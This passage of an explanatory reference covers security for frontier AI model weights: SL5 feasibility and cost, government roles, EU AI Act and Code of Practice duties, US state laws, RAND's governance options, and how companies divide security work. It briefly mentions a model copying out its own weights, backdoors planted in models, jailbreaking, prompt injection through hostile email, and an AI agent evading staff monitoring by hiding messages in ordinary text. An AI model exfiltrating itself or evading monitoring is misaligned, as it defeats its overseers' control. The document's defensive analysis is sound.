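The main reason to doubt that a state can be kept out is that it has many other ways to get in. It can recruit an employee, place one of its own people, or go through a supplier. Ladish gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies involved and used that access to reach others. The US government failed to protect the designs even though it had strong reasons to do so.

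Ladish replies that the problem is hard but needs no new fundamental science. Phones have become much harder to break into over the past decade, partly because they contain separate security chips, and similar hardware could protect weights. He also thinks a defence that isn't impenetrable can still work by making an attack too expensive. States can get into almost any target, but a new software flaw can cost millions of dollars to find and may be useless once the victim notices it, so they have to choose where to use such flaws.

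That reply is convincing for SL4, since a state with hundreds of targets can move on to an easier one. It is weaker for SL5, where the attacker has perhaps a billion dollars and cares about this specific target. An ordinary small or medium-sized company such as Northmoor almost certainly can't keep such an attacker out. Nobody knows whether a rich lab with government help could, because nobody has tried at the necessary scale. This is worth testing, because if such a lab can't, governments would have to rely on treaties or threats of retaliation to protect the most dangerous models.

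Testing whether defences can keep out a state attacker would need testers as good as the real attackers. The professionals that companies hire to break into their systems aren't allowed to plant spies or sabotage a supplier. Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, therefore proposes exercises every three months in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception. The SL5 draft, by contrast, lets a company's own security chief certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues question whether that provides meaningful assurance.

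### Money and time

The available figures are guesses and goals, not costed plans.

| Item | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for SL5 | Perhaps five years | RAND in 2024, as reported by Ladish |
| Share of a lab's budget | About a third | Ladish's own guess |
| Full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo |
| SL5 available to labs | 2028 or 2029 | Goal of the SL5 Task Force |
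| Time to switch it on after that | Within six months | Goal of the SL5 Task Force |

Spending a third of the budget on security would be a serious handicap. A rival with the same budget and ordinary security could spend 50% more on research. If the rival spent all of the extra money on computing power, and methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, its advantage would be worth about five months of progress.

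Nevo argues that competition of this kind stops companies from investing enough in security, since whoever spends most on it falls behind. Companies also bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's peacetime profits don't suffer.

The slowdown in research may be a greater burden than the expense. Rosen says that isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access would slow the labs and carry a real economic cost. Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would hold back a new model for six weeks (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay was meant to prevent misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, not theft, so it shows only that a leading lab will accept a delay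 of weeks. SL5, by contrast, would slow every experiment that involves the weights for as long as it was in force.

Nevo proposes that the government pay for secure chips, software and vetting methods now, and that a lab adopt them only if its models become important enough. He would start with small pilot sites that can run a model but not train one, both to test the technology and to provide emergency shelter for a model that turned out, after training, to be critical to protect. Most research could go on as before, which meets much of the objection about speed.

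The plan does depend on someone recognising in time when to switch on the defences. A lab that needs six months to do so has to decide six months before the first serious attempt at theft, and it can't take back weights stolen while it was deciding. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches SL5 on the current path. The pilot sites and the hardware work are therefore worth starting now, even for people who doubt a full SL5 data centre will ever be necessary.

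### Who would be in control

Most of these proposals give governments a larger role. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and should "be required to". Rosen wants the labs to receive classified threat assessments. Ladish favours a partnership with government, possibly with some nationalisation, because governments have the best attackers to test defences, can screen staff more thoroughly, and can post armed guards. Nevo proposes government-owned data centres run by a public-private partnership, as with the US Department of Energy's national laboratories.

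Ladish doesn't want the government to take over alone. Hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI too, and he thinks most of the best defenders work at technology companies. He is also "quite worried" about a government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology, and wants ways to hold it accountable. But he doesn't see a way to reach SL5 without government involvement.

Putting the leading projects in fewer, better-guarded places would leave attackers fewer weak companies to exploit. It would also give more power to whoever ran those places, and courts, legislators and journalists would find it hard to examine a site with no outside connection and few cleared staff. A government that builds such a site could reduce this danger by clearing independent inspectors from the start, under the same vetting and escort rules as the staff.

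## How laws, company policies and teams divide the work

Laws already give many AI companies security duties, though few will ever need a site with cleared inspectors. Some rules deal mainly with attacks on an AI system, while others cover a model's weights and the buildings that hold them. Companies divide the work differently again in their own policies and in how they organise their staff.

### Two articles of the EU AI Act

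The European Union's AI Act has separate security rules for high-risk AI systems (Article 15) and for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55). High-risk systems include programs that help decide university admissions or rate people's creditworthiness. If a company builds an admissions program on Northmoor's model, Article 15 applies to that company and Article 55 applies to Northmoor.

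Article 15 requires a high-risk system to withstand outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. It lists poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attempts to extract confidential information. This is very close to secure engineering as defined here. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that the article requires only technical solutions for cybersecurity. EU data protection law and NIS 2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, also require organisational measures. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 15 implies them too. The article refers to "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits an outside hacker better than a dishonest employee.

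Nolte and colleagues suggest deciding whether a weakness is specific to AI by imagining the system with its AI model replaced by fixed, human-written rules. If the weakness disappears, it is AI-specific. For example, an admissions program that follows fixed rules has no training data to poison, but someone who stole an administrator's password could still change its decisions. This method gives much the same answers as the fourth question in this reference's test, which asks what must change to stop an attack.

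Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common rule of thumb is six calculations per weight for each token of training text. Training Northmoor's 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 3 × 10^25 calculations, three times the threshold.

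Article 55 covers both company-wide security and the secure engineering of models. The recital that explains it mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, model theft, cyberattacks and ways around a model's safety measures (jailbreaking). Theft is mainly a problem for company-wide security, and jailbreaking mainly for the engineers who build the model.

How much protection counts as "adequate" under Article 55 is uncertain, because Article 15 uses "appropriate" instead. The English words might set different standards, but Nolte and colleagues note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use one word for both. Companies have until December 2027 to settle this for Article 15, when its duties for high-risk systems start to apply. But Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers and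 fine them.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the rules for general-purpose models. According to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, EU regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list, and neither are the six Chinese companies that US agencies accused of distillation. These seven companies must still comply with the Act if they offer general-purpose models in the EU, but they must show their compliance another way.

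According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code's security commitment covers models and their physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. Each company sets a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. The company's security measures depend on this goal. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, mentions blocking unauthorised network access, protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders. A template by METR (2025) adds encrypting the weights and limiting unmonitored access by staff.

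The company must describe its goal and measures in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The code, published by the European Commission (2025), lists RAND's report on model weights as an example of guidance that a company can compare its measures with. A company that replaces one of the measures in the code must explain how the alternative achieves the same objective. It must also attach any available reports from outside security reviewers.

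The AI Office receives the full report, but companies publish only summaries, and CSET notes that they must publish even those only under limited conditions. Outsiders may therefore never learn whether a company's Security Goal includes protection against states.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. If the gap AISI measured between open and closed models' cyber skills also holds for other abilities, the commitment could stop applying to a leading model after about half a year. The exemption is reasonable for the weights, since a thief could download a better model, but less reasonable for the training methods, which an intruder could learn from the same servers and use for years.

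The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. If a company's model leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The code counts the theft of weights as such a breach, including when a model copies out its own weights. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Because the five days begin only when the company learns of the model's involvement, a company that takes three months to notice a breach could still meet the first deadline.

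The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is also voluntary, is narrower. It starts from the security risks that set AI apart from other software, such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Northmoor's model is below the training threshold, so the company could have strict duties for it in Europe and hardly any in California.

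SB 53 requires a developer above both thresholds to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so a company that published and followed a plan suited to stopping lone hackers could comply.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it closely follows California's SB 53, but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. In California, the theft of model weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, a condition the EU code does not have.

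| Rule | Must the company protect its systems? | What must it disclose? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, against attacks on the system | Technical documents for regulators | Often the company itself, before sale |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, including physical infrastructure | Serious incidents, to regulators | The Commission |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, to the company's own Security Goal | A full report to the AI Office, sometimes a public summary | The AI Office and outside reviewers |
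| California's SB 53 | Only as its own framework promises | A public framework and serious incidents | The state can sue, but no outside audit is compulsory |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | The state |

A company can write one document for both Europe and California. In November 2025 METR published a version of its template that marks which passages come from the EU code and which from SB 53.

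### What the companies promise

AI developers' policies mostly tie stronger security to dangerous abilities in their models. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, for example, apply to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. They focus on protecting model weights from specified types of attackers.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger security when a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. It lists types of security controls, such as access management and supply-chain security, rather than levels of attacker. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels (SLs). It recommends about SL2 for most dangerous capabilities, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate that research.

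Google DeepMind's approach makes the most sense for stopping theft, because it gives the strongest protection to the models that would help a thief catch up. It is also easy to compare with other companies' plans, but a company can name a security level without having defences that meet it.

Each company decides for itself when a model has reached a threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group of senior staff advises on these decisions. The framework also calls for regular security audits by outsiders. Outsiders know from Anthropic's published risk reports that it considers its protections insufficient against attacks by states.

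These policies contain little about assets unrelated to a dangerous model. Northmoor's payroll records and customer logs would need the same protection whatever its model could do. In Europe, data protection law covers much of this data.

SB 53 has made such promises more binding, because California can penalise a large developer that breaks its published framework. The law also gives companies a reason to word their promises vaguely.

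### RAND's options for the US government

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), considers how the US government could get AI developers to adopt stronger security. The researchers examined American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care. They count seven sets of rules, although their overview lists eight. They also reviewed published research and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cyber security between January and March 2025.

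The rules studied rely on a body with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or rewards. Where one of these was weak, more organisations failed to comply.

- **Authority.** NERC, the industry body for the American electricity grid, ran a voluntary scheme that some companies did not fully follow. It asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005.
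- **Staff.** The health department's investigators of medical data breaches fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, to only 60 at one point, while complaints and breaches rose sharply.
- **Requirements.** The government did not update its cyber security guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and some plants found it no longer relevant to them.
- **Checking.** Some of the scanners used to test companies that handle payment cards missed known flaws, so insecure companies received certificates.

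Mitch and colleagues then set out four options for AI and compared them.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress makes standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Federal agencies may use AI only from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| An industry body certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
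| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Only the compulsory standards would aim to protect every high-risk developer against attacks by states. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies in person, and government specialists would try to break in. The federal authorisation scheme would affect Northmoor only if it wanted government customers. Under self-regulation, the government could still share intelligence about attackers, help vet staff and offer its own teams to test a company's defences.

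Mitch and colleagues think strict rules may be justified if AI could one day cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger is smaller, but they do not choose between the two. Strict rules could slow American companies or favour large ones that can afford to comply.

The ratings in the table are the researchers' judgements. They could not tell which existing rules produce the best security, because little data is public, and they spoke to relatively few current employees of AI labs. Their case studies also give reason to doubt the "High" ratings for compulsory standards, because such standards would depend on Congress continuing to fund enough skilled inspectors. Congress's authorisation for the chemical programme expired in 2023, so the agency in charge can no longer enforce the rules.

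Even so, the argument for a compulsory minimum security standard is strong. If every developer has to meet it, a company that spends money and time on security no longer falls behind its American rivals for doing so. Self-regulation would be the quickest option to start, but it leaves that problem unsolved.

### Who does the work

Inside a technology company, security work commonly falls to several teams. Titles vary, and one person in a small company may do several of these jobs. Northmoor might divide the work like this:

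| Team | What it looks after | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Product security | The applications and interface that customers use | Stop a hostile email from making an assistant send out files |
| Infrastructure security | The cluster, stored weights, keys and build systems | Limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights |
| Corporate security | Staff accounts, laptops, offices and vendors | Cancel a former employee's access |
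| Model safeguards | The model's refusals, classifiers and monitoring for misuse | Find linked accounts that are distilling the model |

The product security and model safeguards teams do most of the secure engineering. Most of the other two teams' work would be familiar to a bank's security staff, though the files they protect are larger and their attackers may be more determined.

Many of the attacks in earlier sections cross these boundaries. A coding agent with too many permissions involves all four teams, because product engineers choose its tools, the infrastructure team runs its machine, corporate security issues its account, and the safeguards team tests how the model behaves. Each team could reasonably assume that another had checked how these parts work together. Northmoor can prevent this by naming one person who must approve the agent as a whole before it runs. Routine jobs also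 need a named person, including revoking exposed keys, which nobody did at LiteLLM.

The EU code has its own rules about who is responsible. It covers all systemic risks from a model, including those from poor security, and separates four roles:

1. A committee of the board, or an independent body, oversees the work.
2. Senior managers such as the head of research or head of product own the risks that their work creates.
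3. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and may not also run research or product development.
4. An internal auditor or similar person checks whether the system works and reports to the board, with outside help where appropriate.

This arrangement makes the head of research responsible for the risks of moving fast, while an executive with no product to launch monitors those risks. The code lets smaller companies simplify the arrangement by giving oversight to one board member and monitoring to one senior manager, and it does not require that manager to stay out of research and product development. If Northmoor qualified, the manager who monitors the risks could also run the work that creates them.

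### How many people, and what they need to know

Few people work on the hardest of these problems. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, estimated that about 120 people had significantly advanced five neglected areas of AI security. The areas are:

- protecting models and algorithms from theft and tampering;
- controlling who may use dangerous abilities;
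- verifying how others use computing power;
- using AI workers that may not be trustworthy;
- preventing, finding and stopping AI systems that run without permission.

Many of the 120 people work on these problems only part of the time. Chaver estimated that their combined effort equals 40 to 60 full-time jobs. She listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many people at each worked on relevant projects. She calls her investigation "relatively shallow" and says she probably missed independent and unpublished work.

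Chaver's estimate counts people who had advanced these fields in ways that matter for existential risk. It leaves out most of those who reset passwords, patch servers or review code, so it doesn't measure how many security staff AI companies have. Anthropic alone assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security in August 2026. By the same rough method, Chaver estimated that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and 120 to 150 on securing code that AI writes.

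The shortage is worst between research and use. Chaver describes a sequence in which a policy organisation defines a problem, a technical organisation builds a solution, and companies adopt it through sales, standards or law. Location checks for chips followed this sequence. The policy institute IAPS promoted the idea, the US government's AI Action Plan mentioned it, and Nvidia developed a feature to check location. For many other proposals, nobody outside the labs is building anything. Chaver particularly wants experienced security engineers from AI labs, large cloud companies or national security, along with people who understand AI hardware and people who can write standards.

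80,000 Hours agrees that infrastructure, verification and hardware are the areas most short of people. It says AI is easier to learn than security. Recruits can teach themselves the AI they need, which is mostly conceptual, but learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice. Both organisations want to draw people into the field, so they have some reason to make the move sound easy. But the advice fits the evidence in earlier sections, since most routes to a model's weights are not specific to AI.

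An experienced security engineer would still have to learn how developers train a model, what its architecture is and where its data, code and chips come from. The engineer would also need to change some habits from ordinary software, because they may be unable to patch a backdoor out of a model's weights or filter out every hostile prompt.

Security teams often monitor for employees who download too much or log in at strange hours. 80,000 Hours warns that this monitoring may not catch an AI agent that acts against its owner. The agent may have wider access than any employee, work across many systems faster than people can respond, and hide messages in ordinary text. At Northmoor, the engineer who sets the alarms would need help from someone who knows how the company's agents normally behave.
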